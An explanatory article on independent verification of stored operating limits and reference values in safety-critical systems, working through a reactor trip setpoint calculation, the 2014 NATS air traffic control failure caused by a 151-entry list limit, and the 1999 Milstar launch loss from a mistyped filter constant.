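# Independent verification of operating limits in safety-critical systems and AI deployments

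## What an operating limit is and what it means to check one independently

Safety-critical systems are machines, software and procedures whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include aircraft, nuclear reactors, railway signalling, radiotherapy machines and, depending on where people use them, some artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most safety-critical systems rely on stored numbers, such as the highest pressure at which a reactor may run, the weight an airline assumes for a passenger, or the dose a treatment machine delivers at a given setting. Software compares a measurement with such a number, or uses the number in a calculation, and acts on the result. If the number is wrong, an accident can happen even when the software works exactly as programmed.

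An operating limit is a boundary on a system's state, inputs or use within which someone has judged the system safe. Part 53 of the US nuclear rules uses "operating limits" in a similar sense, for limits that a plant can't exceed without risking the failure of a function needed for safety. Developers of automated vehicles and AI systems describe a wider set of conditions, called the operational design domain. A reference value is a stored number that a system relies on when it computes or checks something. It need not be a limit. For example, a standard passenger weight isn't one, but an error in it affects every calculation that uses it. Margin is the distance between an operating limit and the point at which engineers expect harm.

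The same limit can exist in several versions. The intended value is the one that the engineering analysis or the rule calls for, and the loaded value is the one that the running system uses. The two should be equal, but someone has to check that they are. Verification means checking that a value or product matches its specification, and validation means finding out whether the specification suits the use. An inspector who confirms that a pressure switch operates at the specified 960 pounds per square inch has verified the switch. Testing the switch again can't show whether 960 is low enough to protect that reactor, which is a question of validation.

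### Deriving a reactor trip setpoint

Nuclear engineering clearly shows how a limit is derived, because reactor designers have published their calculations. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when a measured quantity such as pressure reaches a set value, the trip setpoint. Engineers work back to the setpoint from the safety limit, which protects the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. The analytical limit is short of the safety limit, and the plant's accident calculations assume that protective action has begun by the time the quantity reaches it. The gap between the two limits allows for modelling errors and the time equipment takes to respond. Engineers place the setpoint short of the analytical limit because no instrument measures pressure exactly.

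Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), written for a reactor design called mPower, contains a worked example for one pressure channel, meaning the sensor and electronics that together measure one quantity. The numbers are typical ones and do not describe a real plant. The analytical limit is 1047.0 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The channel covers 100 to 1200 psig, a span of 1100, and the engineers list seven errors that could make it read wrongly:

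| Source of error | % of span | psi | psi squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor accuracy | 0.25 | 2.75 | 7.6 |
| Sensor drift between calibrations | 1.25 | 13.75 | 189.1 |
| Power supply variation | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Tolerance allowed when technicians set the sensor | 0.50 | 5.50 | 30.3 |
| Error of the test equipment | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Environment (temperature, humidity, radiation, vibration) | 2.50 | 27.50 | 756.3 |
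| Accuracy of the digital protection system | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

The squares add up to about 985, and the square root of that is 31.4 psi. Simply adding the seven errors would have given 51.8 psi. Engineers use the smaller figure because independent errors are as likely to push the reading up as down, and all seven will rarely reach their worst values in the same direction at once. The environmental term supplies about three quarters of the sum of squares, so a mistake there would affect the result far more than one in the power supply figure.

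Each error in such a sum must be large enough to cover 95 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, accepts this criterion. Its *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard that contains it. Under the standard, engineers who have too little data for a statistical estimate are to choose a bounding value and document the basis for it.

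The rest is subtraction. Taking 31.4 from 1047.0 gives 1015.6 psig, the highest setpoint that still protects the analytical limit. The engineers then take off a further 55.0 psi, five percent of the span, and arrive at 960.6 psig, the value for the instrument. In general form, for a quantity that is dangerous when it rises:

setpoint = analytical limit − [√(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) + bias] − extra allowance

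Here the e terms are the independent errors. In nuclear documents, "margin" means the extra allowance, which is narrower than the definition above. It comes from engineering judgement, and Babcock & Wilcox justifies it as room for rounding and for the assumptions behind the calculation. Lowering the setpoint further would not necessarily make the plant safer, because normal operation reaches up to 892 psig, only 68.6 psi below the trip, and a smaller gap would cause needless shutdowns. NuScale, another reactor designer, warned in its 2018 setpoint report that overly cautious setpoints may reduce overall safety by making protective systems act more often.

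A bias is an error that always has the same sign, as when a sensor always reads low. It does not average out, so engineers add it in full, outside the square root. Babcock & Wilcox assumes none in its example. NuScale includes one when it calculates the error in steam superheat, which is how far the steam's temperature is above its boiling point. The random errors are 2.75 and 1.87 percent of span, and the bias is 1 percent. The square root of the sum of the squared random errors is about 3.3 percent, and adding the bias brings the total to 4.3 percent. If the engineers had put the bias under the square root, they would have got 3.5 percent and placed the setpoint too close to the limit. NuScale also does not let biases of opposite sign cancel each other.

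When errors share a cause, engineers add them together first and then square the total as if it were a single error. If, for illustration, heat in the sensor's room caused both the drift and the environmental error in the table, the two would total 41.25 psi, and the allowance for the whole channel would rise from 31.4 to 41.7 psi. The extra 55 psi would cover the increase in this case. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether two errors share a cause. The example states that there are no known dependencies, and someone who knows the equipment has to decide whether that is true.

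### Who approves and controls a limit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, sets out good practice in its 2022 safety guide, *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*. The guide's recommendations do not bind states. Under the guide, the company that operates the plant develops the initial limits with the plant's designers, early enough to leave time for an independent assessment, which the operator itself commissions. The limits should rest on a safety analysis of the individual plant, and each should have a written justification. Each should also use quantities that staff can measure, directly where possible, so that they can tell whether it has been breached. If staff cannot tell whether the plant is within its limits, they should bring it to a safe state without delay.

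Later changes to the limits go through the same process. The operator assesses and approves them, and the regulator may have to approve them too. A temporary change, such as one made to run physics tests on a new core, needs at least the same level of assessment and approval as a permanent one. The IAEA also wants people other than the operating staff to check regularly that the plant complies with its limits.

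In the United States, the limits are part of the licence under 10 CFR 50.36, *Technical specifications* in the eCFR. A company applying to run a reactor proposes technical specifications derived from its safety analysis report, and the NRC can add others. The specifications include safety limits and the settings of automatic protective devices. For each safety limit, the company must choose the protective setting so that automatic action corrects the problem before the plant exceeds the limit. If the plant does exceed it, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and investigate, and may not restart until the NRC authorises it.

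The two texts differ on where to record the reasons for a limit. The American applicant must summarise them in its application, but they do not become part of the technical specifications. The IAEA recommends keeping them in the same documentation as the limits, so that staff know why each limit matters. Without the reasons, a reviewer can confirm that the plant uses a limit but cannot tell whether the limit still makes sense.

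In the United States, a nuclear plant's operator may ask to move its setpoints out of the technical specifications and into a setpoint control programme. Once the NRC has approved the programme, including the method of calculation, the operator can revise the values without a licence amendment. The NRC then checks the method rather than each setpoint, and the operator has to make sure that each value follows from that method.

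### How a value comes to be wrong

An operating limit can be wrong because engineers derived it badly, because someone copied or loaded a sound value incorrectly, or because later changes to the system or its use made it obsolete. These failures call for different checks, and a check that is good at finding one may be useless for finding the others.

Early American setpoints were badly derived. According to NuScale, the first technical specifications gave trip setpoints with no allowance for drift, the slow wandering of an instrument between calibrations. To gain operating room, plants sometimes calibrated their instruments without leaving enough margin for drift. The instruments drifted past the limits, and operators had to file numerous reports of abnormal occurrences. Copying the setpoints carefully could not have prevented this, because the specified values themselves left out drift.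 The ISA, a society of instrumentation engineers, sponsored a review of the problem in April 1975, and the NRC issued revised guidance in November 1976.

Copying can also introduce errors, because a limit usually passes through several documents before it reaches a machine. In an example from an NRC explanatory text, if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1325 psig, the technical specifications will impose a limit of 1325 psig. Staff then carry values into calibration procedures, and technicians carry them into instruments. When American plants set up formal programmes to evaluate their setpoints, they found conflicts between the setpoints in their calibration procedures and the results of their engineering calculations. The NRC attributes these conflicts partly to errors in the pass marks for instrument tests, and partly to people misunderstanding how a measured setpoint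 related to the value in the licence. The number served a slightly different purpose in each document, so its meaning could change from one to the next.

Obsolescence is harder to see because the original work contains no mistake. Suppose a sensor's maker specifies a drift of 0.25 percent of span over six months, and the plant extends the time between calibrations from six months to 24. If the drift in each six-month period is independent of the last, the root of the sum of squares gives 0.5 percent over the longer interval. If the sensor keeps drifting in the same direction, the total is 1 percent. NRC staff and the industry have long discussed which calculation is right. Either way, the old allowance of 0.25 percent is now too small, although the setpoint and the calculation behind it haven't changed. New equipment and ageing can have the same effect, so the IAEA recommends periodic review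 of the limits even at a plant that nobody has modified.

### Why a wrong limit can stay hidden

If a technician entered 1060.6 psig in the pressure channel where the engineers intended 960.6, the trip would lie above the analytical limit of 1047.0, so the protection might come too late. Daily operation would look the same as with the right value, because the plant runs at 892 psig or below, the gauges read correctly and the trip does not activate. Years of trouble-free running are therefore weak evidence that the limit is correct, since they show mainly that the pressure never came near it.

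An equal error in the cautious direction would be found quickly. If the instrument were set to 860.6, the reactor would trip during normal operation and staff would look for the reason. Errors that go unnoticed for years therefore tend to be on the dangerous side.

Periodic tests should find the rest, but whether they do depends on where the tester gets the expected value. In Babcock & Wilcox's scheme, technicians measure the pressure at which the channel trips. A result within 5.5 psi of the setpoint needs no action, one within 15.1 psi calls for recalibration, and one further out means the channel is inoperable. If the wrong entry came from the calibration procedure and the technician uses the same procedure for the test, the channel trips at 1060.6 psig, matches the procedure, and passes. A tester who takes the permitted range from the original calculation, 945.5 to 975.7 psig, finds that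 the channel trips about 85 psi above that range and stops the plant from relying on it. The IAEA recommends this kind of cross-check, in which the limits and procedures are compared with the safety analysis report.

The standard that the NRC endorses points out that engineers can easily weaken an instrument's test by reusing the conservative estimate of error from the setpoint calculation. A large estimate is cautious when they choose the setpoint, because it keeps the setpoint further from the analytical limit. In the test, however, a large estimate lets the instrument stray further before it fails the test, which can hide a fault, so the cautious choice is a small one.

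### What makes a check independent

A check is independent when its data, method and people do not share the likely sources of error of the system being checked. If they do share one, a single fault can cause errors in both the system and the check, which engineers call a common-cause failure. There are several kinds of independence, each a matter of degree, and a check can be strong in one and weak in another.

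Independence of data means that the checker starts from a different source. In the pressure example, this was the only difference between the test that passed and the test that failed. This kind of independence applies to measurements as well as documents. If technicians use the same faulty gauge to calibrate a sensor and later to test it, the two readings will agree and both will be wrong.

A checker who uses new data can still repeat the first engineer's mistake by using the same method. Independence of method means getting the answer a different way, for example by measuring what the first engineer calculated. In September 2002, while reviewing one plant's application, the NRC raised the concern that some methods in the industry's recommended practice could give test limits that were not conservative enough. Two engineers at different plants who both followed that practice correctly could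 have checked each other's work without finding this problem.

Independence of person guards against slips and against authors' tendency to read what they meant to write. The IAEA recommends that a procedure be verified by people who did not write it and, wherever possible, validated by someone who neither drafted nor reviewed it. This kind of independence is the easiest to arrange and probably the easiest to overrate, because a second reader who works from the same source will catch an arithmetic error but not a wrong starting figure.

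Organisational independence affects a checker's motive and authority to object. Operators who calibrated their plants too close to the limits in the 1970s wanted operating room, and a colleague with the same production targets would find it hard to object. An outside body has less to lose by objecting, and a regulator can also refuse permission to run. An assessor commissioned by the operator is somewhere between a colleague and a regulator. But organisational independence does not by itself provide new data. A regulator who reads only the applicant's own calculation may miss a false measurement that a plant technician with a separately calibrated gauge would quickly find.

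## The UK air traffic control failure of 2014: a capacity limit set at 151 instead of 193

At 14:44 UTC on Friday 12 December 2014, air traffic controllers at Swanwick, in southern England, lost the computer system that supplied their flight data. They were handling high-level traffic over England and Wales for NATS, which provides en route air traffic control in the UK. The main server and its standby had both shut down because a program checked the number of staff roles in use against the wrong maximum. NATS and the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), set up an independent enquiry. Its final report, *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), traces the fault to individual lines of code.

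The system that failed, the System Flight Server, took flight plans from a national database, added updates such as controllers' clearances, and sent each workstation the data its user needed. To do this, it had to track which roles each workstation was covering. These changed through the day, because controllers combine sectors of airspace when traffic is light and split them when it is heavy. The designers therefore gave every role its own identifier, called an Atomic Function, such as "Sector 7 Planner" or the military role "Mil East". The system could support up to 193 Atomic Functions in total, of which at most 151 could be for civil controllers and supervisors.

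### A list with room for civil roles only

The fault was in Waafu28, a small module written in the programming language Ada. It was meant to list every workstation that was controlling any Atomic Function, civil or military, and a comment at the top described this purpose. The code matched the comment and went through a table of roles, adding the civil, military and supervisor entries to the list.

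In Ada, a programmer declares a list's type, and in this case the type set the list's maximum size. The programmer had given the list the type "Workstation_List_T", which was defined in another module and took its size from the constant "Max_Civil_Atomic_Functions". The list therefore had room for only 151 roles, although it was meant to hold all 193.

The program used the civil maximum of 151 for a list that also included military roles, when the limit should have been 193. Nobody had miscalculated or mistyped a number. Both maximums were correct, so an inspector who compared each of them with the airspace design would have found nothing wrong. To find the error, the inspector also had to check where the program used the number.

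The fault was present by 1998 and may date from 1994. The software was developed from an American project that had no military controllers, and Walmsley and colleagues think this might explain the original design. If so, the limit was correct at first and became obsolete when the British version added military roles.

In the reactor example, a setpoint that was too low would soon have caused needless shutdowns, which would have exposed the error. The limit at Swanwick was also too low, but the error went unnoticed for twelve years of service because the server had never had to list more than 151 roles.

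### From a wrong button to a double shutdown

On 11 December 2014, NATS added more military controller roles, and the number of Atomic Functions in use reached 153 for the first time. Nothing failed immediately, because the server ran the faulty check only when a workstation requested Watching Mode.

Watching Mode showed a copy of the data on another workstation. NATS had used it for training while preparing the system for service. In 1998 NATS decided that controllers did not need the mode and told them not to use it, but left it in the software. A controller could still enter it by pressing "Sign Off" instead of the neighbouring "Open Sectors" button. Controllers had mentioned that this happened occasionally. After the failure, NATS found from its logs that it happened several times a week and had already happened once earlier that day.

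At 14:44 a controller made the same mistake. The software could accept a Watching request only if a single workstation already controlled all the roles in question. To check this, the server began listing the workstations and their roles. The list had room for 151 entries but there were 153, so the program raised an exception, which is how Ada signals an error.

An exception passes up the chain of calling procedures until it reaches one with instructions for handling it. Waafu28 and the list module beneath it were general-purpose code, so their programmers could not have known what a given request was for. A procedure two levels above Waafu28 dealt only with Watching requests. It could have refused the request and sent back an error message, and the server would have kept running. But it had no instructions for this exception, so the exception reached a catch-all handler at the top of the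 program. That handler, intended mainly for hardware problems, shut the server down. The designers had chosen a shutdown because a server out of step with the workstations might show controllers wrong data.

The standby server then took over. After a switch, workstations resend recent commands so that the new server can catch up. This works well when the first server has a broken component. This time, the commands included the Watching request. The standby ran the same code with the same limit of 151, so it raised the same exception and shut down too.

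The two servers ran on independent hardware and had never failed together since entering service in 2002. But they ran the same software, and the repeated commands gave them the same input. Once the first server had failed on that request, the second was bound to fail too, and a third server with the same software would also have failed.

### Effects and diagnosis

Controllers still had radar and radio, and they coordinated flights by voice while NATS stopped departures from the London airports and restricted traffic from the rest of Europe. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or five miles apart horizontally, and the Enquiry found no evidence that any came closer.

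One server was back in use at 15:49, and NATS lifted the last restriction at 20:30. NATS attributed 14,863 minutes of delay across 353 flights to the failure, an average of about 42 minutes each. The total excludes about 150 cancelled flights and up to 20 diversions. NATS estimated that the delays, cancellations and diversions directly affected 65,000 passengers. Including knock-on delays, it estimated that the failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers that day.

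Engineers found the fault within hours, although the application had more than two million lines of code. The system logged button presses, messages and exceptions, and linked each exception to the source code that raised it. Engineers from Lockheed Martin, which had played a major part in writing the software, could read the logs live from Britain and the United States. By 16:19 managers knew that too many Atomic Functions might be involved, and by about 19:00 the engineers believed they understood the cause.

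At 19:36 the NATS manager in charge heard that the real maximum was 151 whenever a workstation entered Watching Mode, and that 142 functions were active. At 20:45 engineers corrected the count to 153. For more than an hour, NATS had believed it was nine below the limit when it was two above, and in that time it had put the standby back into service. If a workstation had entered Watching Mode again, the server could have shut down again. The manager ordered staff to take seven functions out of use, and NATS began to monitor the count almost in real time. Engineers corrected the code on 18 December and installed the new version overnight on 7–8 January 2015.

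### Why inspection and testing passed the module

Reviewers had formally inspected Waafu28 in October 1994. They found several faults, which the programmers corrected, but missed the error in the size of the list. The name "Workstation_List_T" did not show that the type was for civil roles only, and a reviewer would have had to open another module to find out. Even so, the Enquiry thought inspection was more likely than testing to catch the error, because the programmers should have known how the type was defined.

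The written requirement specified which roles a workstation could watch but gave no maximum number of roles, so it was little help to reviewers or testers. Testers would have needed to get the figure of 193 from another source to test the module at full size, and it is unclear whether that figure had been settled when the tests took place in November 1994.

The module, Waafu28, passed all six of its tests. One measured decision coverage, which is whether the tests have made every condition in the program come out both true and false at least once, and the module scored 100 percent. According to Walmsley and colleagues, a table of seven entries (three civil roles, three military roles and one supervisor) would have been enough for that score. Seven entries fill less than five percent of a list with 151 places. Tests can therefore exercise every branch of the code without showing whether the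 list can overflow when it holds more data.

The standard for this class of software also called for boundary testing, in which testers try values at the edges of the permitted range, but each module could pass such tests while the combination was wrong. For Waafu28, the obvious boundary was the end of the incoming table, which testers could reach with a short table. For the list module, it was the maximum size. A tester who exceeded that size would have seen an exception and recorded a pass, since the module is supposed to refuse extra entries. Many parts of the program used the list module, and its testers had no reason to ask whether a limit of 151 suited this particular use.

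Tests of the whole system might have caught the mismatch, but they used too few roles:

| Occasion | Atomic Functions in use | More than 151? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests, reported in 1999 | Over 130 but fewer than 151 | No |
| Usual laboratory set-up before the failure | 146 (141 controllers, 5 supervisors) | No |
| Live operation, 12 December 2014 | 153 | Yes |

Some of the acceptance tests used Watching Mode. The laboratory could reach 193 functions, but testers preferred 146 because it was closer to real operations. The Enquiry notes in their defence that testing every combination of workstation modes, at one second each, would take about 100 years. This is a weaker reason for never testing at the maximum the system was supposed to support. A single Watching request with 193 functions in use would have exposed the fault, even if the test traffic was artificial.

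NATS also had a warning in 1996, when a similar fault in another function of the same software package caused both servers to fail during development. NATS fixed that function, but the Enquiry found no evidence that anyone searched the rest of the package for the same mistake. It considered this understandable because engineers were receiving many problem reports every day.

### The Enquiry's verdict and what followed

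Walmsley and colleagues judged the development process to be "thorough and professional" and ahead of its time when first set up. They estimated about two known faults per 10,000 lines of code, a rate comparable with that of good safety-critical software. But the estimate covers only code written or changed in the last five versions, so it reveals little about a module from 1994. They acknowledge that it also leaves out faults nobody has found yet.

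The Enquiry's recommendations nevertheless address the gaps that let this fault through. It recommended that programmers choose names that make the purpose of data clear, and that inspectors look up type definitions in other modules and check that each use of a utility suits its context. It also recommended that NATS consider building a facility to test its next generation of systems at full capacity, and weigh the costs and benefits of static analysis, in which a tool examines source code without running it and can sometimes prove that no exception will occur. The Enquiry thought such a tool might have found the fault, depending on how well it could follow connections between modules.

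A commentator in The Conversation was more critical, arguing that static analysis could already detect faults of this kind in the 1990s and that programming students learn to avoid them. The same article questioned the panel's independence, since its members included NATS's operations chief and a CAA director. The Enquiry said that officials from the organisations concerned would help it understand specialist information, and that the independent chairman managed conflicts of interest. Neither side reports running a 1990s static analysis tool on the code, so whether one would have detected the fault remains an open question.

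NATS (2015) promised to carry out the recommendations addressed to it. The CAA's *Implementation of the recommendations from the independent enquiry into the NATS systems* (2016) lists NATS's main actions, including a review of the software assurance and testing its future systems would need. The list does not name cross-module inspection or static analysis. The accounting firm KPMG and Sir Robert Walmsley both reviewed NATS's work, and Walmsley concluded that the company had taken the recommendations seriously. In a letter of 2 November 2016, summarised on the CAA's *Air Traffic Control NATS system failure enquiry* web page, the regulator said it was satisfied on all 21 recommendations to NATS and planned to look again after twelve months.

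Identical standby software caused problems again on 28 August 2023, in a different NATS system that processes incoming flight plans. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris contained the code DVL, which stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused the two, calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, raised an exception and stopped. The standby then received the same plan and also stopped, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software. The failure affected more than 700,000 people.

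NATS had a written requirement for how the software should treat duplicate codes, but the manufacturer left that logic out by mistake. According to NATS's own investigation, testing missed the omission because the formal test programme did not include the rare combination of conditions that triggered the failure.

NATS told the review panel that it uses diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, and that cost is the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere. The panel recommended that NATS review its software assurance process and its policy on software diversity. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) lists both recommendations as complete. The second called only for a policy review and an explanation of which systems have diverse software, so NATS could complete it without giving the flight-plan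 standby a different program.

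## The Milstar satellite loss of 1999: one wrong constant in a rocket's software

The US Air Force lost a Milstar satellite on 30 April 1999 because someone preparing the rocket's software mistyped a number that engineers had calculated correctly. Milstar satellites gave the US military secure, jam-resistant communications. The Air Force launched this one, the third, from Cape Canaveral on the rocket Titan IV B-32. It was meant to reach geosynchronous orbit, 22,300 miles up, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, but it ended up in a useless orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles high. The satellite had cost about $800 million and the launcher another $433 million.

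An Air Force board investigated the loss. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later used the board's report in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* to examine why so many checks had missed the error.

### How the constant changed

The Centaur, the rocket's upper stage, steered with two programs from different companies. Honeywell's measurement software worked out how the vehicle was moving, and Lockheed Martin's flight control software used the results to command the engines. The measurement software filtered the roll rate, the speed at which the vehicle turns about its long axis, to stop the Centaur from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite. The satellite's manufacturer had asked for the filter and later decided it was unnecessary. Lockheed Martin kept it for consistency across all Milstar flights, so the software still contained a function that nobody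 needed, as Swanwick's did with Watching Mode.

Lockheed Martin's control dynamics engineers, who designed the filter, had listed its constants in a memo of December 1997, which also gave the location of an electronic copy. In February 1999 a flight software engineer began merging more than 700 constants, some from files and some from paper, into the "load tape" that the rocket would use. The electronic copy was no longer there, so he started from a different file, which left him only five values to type by hand, all for the roll filter. One of them, I1(25), should have been -1.992476, entered as -0.1992476 with an exponent of one, meaning "multiply by ten". He entered an exponent of zero, so the loaded value was -0.1992476, a tenth of the intended value.

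The effect was far larger than tenfold, because the wrong constant reduced the measured roll rate to zero or nearly zero. A common type of digital filter shows how this can happen, though the Centaur's may have differed in detail. Such a filter calculates each output from recent inputs and from its own last two outputs. When the vehicle turns steadily, the output is proportional to

1 / (1 + a₁ + a₂)

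where a₁ and a₂ are the constants that multiply the two earlier outputs. Suppose that a₁ is -1.992476 and, for illustration, that a₂ is 0.993. The divisor is then 0.000524. If a₁ becomes -0.1992476, the divisor rises to about 1.794 and the output shrinks by a factor of about 3,400. The designer had chosen constants that almost cancel each other, and the typing error destroyed the balance.

### Three burns

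The Centaur was to fire its main engines three times, first to enter a parking orbit, then to climb towards geosynchronous height, and finally to make the orbit circular. During the first burn, the flight control software received a roll rate near zero however fast the vehicle was rolling. Its commands made the Centaur roll back and forth, which made the liquid fuel in its tanks slosh. By the end of the burn, about eleven and a half minutes after liftoff, the motion had spread to the other two axes, pitch and yaw. The software also miscalculated when to shut down the engines, and the Centaur was tumbling when it entered the wrong parking orbit.

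Small thrusters then steadied the vehicle in pitch and yaw, but used almost 85 percent of their propellant. The second burn, which was longer than the first, began an hour and six minutes after liftoff. After about two minutes, the software had lost control of all three axes. The thrusters ran out of propellant about twelve minutes after the burn ended, so nothing could stop the tumbling during the third burn.

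Ground controllers gained control of the satellite six hours and 14 minutes after liftoff, but the tumbling had damaged it. They moved it to an orbit where it would not endanger other satellites and shut it down on 10 May.

### What each check examined

The wrong constant passed through several checks, most of which never compared the loaded value with the intended one:

| Check | What it examined | Value of I1(25) it used |
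|---|---|---|
| Control dynamics engineer | Printout of the load tape against the 1997 memo | Loaded and intended |
| Quality assurance | Signatures on the sign-off report | None |
| Lockheed Martin's system test laboratory | Flight software with a simulation file | Intended |
| Analex, Cleveland office | Design of the autopilot | Intended |
| Analex, Denver office: simulation | Flight software with default constants | Default |
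| Analex, Denver office: data check | Constants before and after format conversion | Loaded, on both sides |

The flight software engineer's supervisor did not check the typed values, so the check fell to the control dynamics engineer who had designed the constants. He compared two paper lists by eye, but they used different formats for decimals and exponents, and he signed off without noticing the wrong exponent. He did not know that a colleague had typed the values by hand or that no simulation would test them before launch. Leveson thinks he might have taken more care if he had known. His own supervisor did not review the sign-off report.

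Quality assurance staff confirmed that the report had the proper signatures, which was all their plan required, and left checking the constants to the engineers. They had rated producing the constants as low risk because it had caused no trouble on earlier flights.

Honeywell tested its measurement software without the load tape. Lockheed Martin's laboratory tested the two companies' programs together, but used filter constants from a simulation file built from the original, correct design values. The laboratory's founders had built it to run the actual flight constants, but after a series of corporate mergers the engineers working there did not know it could. After the accident it emerged that a run with the flight constants would have exposed the error.

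Analex, the contractor for independent verification and validation, divided the work between two offices. The Cleveland office validated the autopilot's design from a report that gave the correct value of I1(25), so it found no error. The Denver office verified that the software implemented the design, but ran it with default constants. Its engineers thought their rigid-body simulation would not exercise the filter enough to test the real values. They learned after the accident that the simulation would have revealed the tenfold error if they had run it with those values.

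Analex's Denver office did handle the wrong number in another check, which tested whether constants were within a permitted range and stayed the same when converted from one format to another. Lockheed Martin had supplied the reference data, which came from the sign-off report and already contained the mistake, so the wrong value matched before and after conversion. Although Analex was a separate company with its own staff, it had no independent source for the constant in this comparison.

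### A warning lost between voicemail and email

About a week before launch, Lockheed Martin staff at Cape Canaveral noticed that the filtered roll rates were much lower than expected. Neither they nor more senior engineers at the site could explain why. On Friday 23 April, a guidance engineer left a voicemail for the head of control dynamics in Denver, saying that the roll rate had changed significantly when the latest filter constants were entered and asking him to call her or her supervisor. She also emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday until Monday, when the engineer was working the second shift.

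The head of control dynamics and the engineer who had specified the constants listened to the voicemail together and called the supervisor, who could not find the email during the call. By the time he called back, the engineer who knew the constants best had left the room. The two managers agreed that the change was an expected result of the new flight tape. Nobody in Denver asked for a printout of the readings or spoke to the woman who had reported them. According to the board, staff were unsure how to record the problem because it was a "concern" and not a "deviation".

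There was still a simple way to find the error. A rocket on the launch pad turns with the Earth, and at Cape Canaveral's latitude an upright one rolls about its long axis at roughly 7 degrees an hour. The software was reporting zero, as Leveson notes in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. Comparing the two figures would have checked the software against a reference independent of the memo, the tape and the sign-off report. But no one was assigned to monitor the rate, and the launch staff had no expected figure to compare it with.

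On launch day, an engineer with the Air Force's launch squadron noticed the low rates and checked the gyroscopes, the sensors that measure rotation. The checking program used default filter constants, so it reported that the gyroscopes were sensing the Earth's rotation correctly. That was true, but the fault was in the filter that processed their readings. A second squadron engineer also saw the low rates but could not identify the problem.

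Craig (2010), in *High Technology Systems with Low Technology Failures*, a presentation for NASA's launch services programme, argued that analysis of the prelaunch test data could have revealed the wrong value. He called it "in specification but out of family", meaning that it was within the permitted range but unlike earlier values. Accounts differ on how much the engineers knew. According to The Space Review's *Launch failures*, they spotted the constant during guidance simulations but thought it unimportant. Leveson, reporting the board's version, says they saw only the symptom. Her account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and draws directly on the investigation.

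### Leveson's reading of the accident

The Aerospace Corporation, which had provided independent monitoring for the mission, later summarised the cause in one line of a list of launch failures as an exponent error in a manually entered roll filter value. Leveson considers explanations of this kind too shallow to prevent the next accident. Neither program failed, since the measurement software applied the constant it had and the flight control software responded as designed to the roll rate it received. The loss came from how the two programs interacted when given bad data, and from the organisation's lack of a reliable way to keep bad data out.

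Her method, called STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, whether a program, an engineer or a manager, needs a goal, the means to act, feedback, and an accurate picture of what it controls. The flight control software had a false picture of the Centaur's roll. People were also wrong about the testing, since each group assumed that another had run the software with the real load tape. The board could not find anyone responsible for the whole process of producing the flight software.

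The evidence for this reading is strong, because both the laboratory and Analex's Denver office would have caught the error if they had used the flight values. More care within Analex's Cleveland office would have made no difference. The control dynamics engineer is a partial exception, because he had both numbers in front of him and might have noticed the error if they had been listed in a single format.

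Leveson also traces the gaps to decisions higher up. The Air Force's programme office had no full-time staff for the Titan/Centaur software, which it considered "mature, stable, and had not experienced problems in the past". Since 1994 it had cut the Aerospace Corporation's support for monitoring software development by more than half. The Air Force was also launching faster. Four Titan IVs flew between August 1998 and April 1999, and three of the missions failed. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Finds Deep Flaws in Key Lockheed Unit* (1999) that an outside panel set up after these and other failures found that the Lockheed Martin division responsible was skimping on quality controls to save money.

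Leveson praises the board for looking beyond the typing error, but lists questions it did not pursue. One is whether the flight control software could have included plausibility checks, for example to flag a roll rate that stayed at zero while the vehicle was visibly disturbed in other ways. She cautions that the Centaur may have had no safe way to recover in flight even if the software had detected the problem. On the pad, the same check could have stopped the countdown. The board also did not establish why engineers used voicemail and email instead of a formal system for reporting problems, or whether each of the bodies overseeing the work assumed another was checking the constants.

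### What aviation rules now require

Rules for aircraft software now explicitly cover this kind of data. The main standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), manufacturers may use DO-178C to show that their software meets the regulations, or propose another method. The European regulator, EASA, has aligned its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* with the American circular as far as practicable.

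DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for data that changes how software behaves without changing the program itself. The Centaur's load tape would fit that description. The standard has two objectives for a file of such data, which its predecessor lacked. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a user group of the standard's publishers, explains them in an informational paper on how the two differ:

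- **Correct and complete.** The file must have the structure that the software requirements define and contain nothing they do not define. Each element must have the correct value, be consistent with the others and comply with its specified attributes.
- **Verified in full.** The manufacturer must show that verification has covered every element.

Developers assign software a level from A, where an error could be catastrophic, down to E, where an error has no effect on safety. The correctness objective applies even at Level D. The coverage objective applies at Levels A, B and C, and at A and B someone other than the developer must do the verification. One way to meet the coverage objective is to record, for each element, the test that covered it and the result. An accurate record of this kind for the Centaur would have included an entry for I1(25) showing that no simulation had used the loaded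 value.

The error could still have happened under these rules. The control dynamics engineer's signature was supposed to establish that each value was correct, and a modern manufacturer could still leave that check to a tired reader with two printouts. If a tool fills in the file and nobody verifies the result against both objectives, the tool must be qualified, meaning formally shown to be reliable. Tools that automate the verification must be qualified too.

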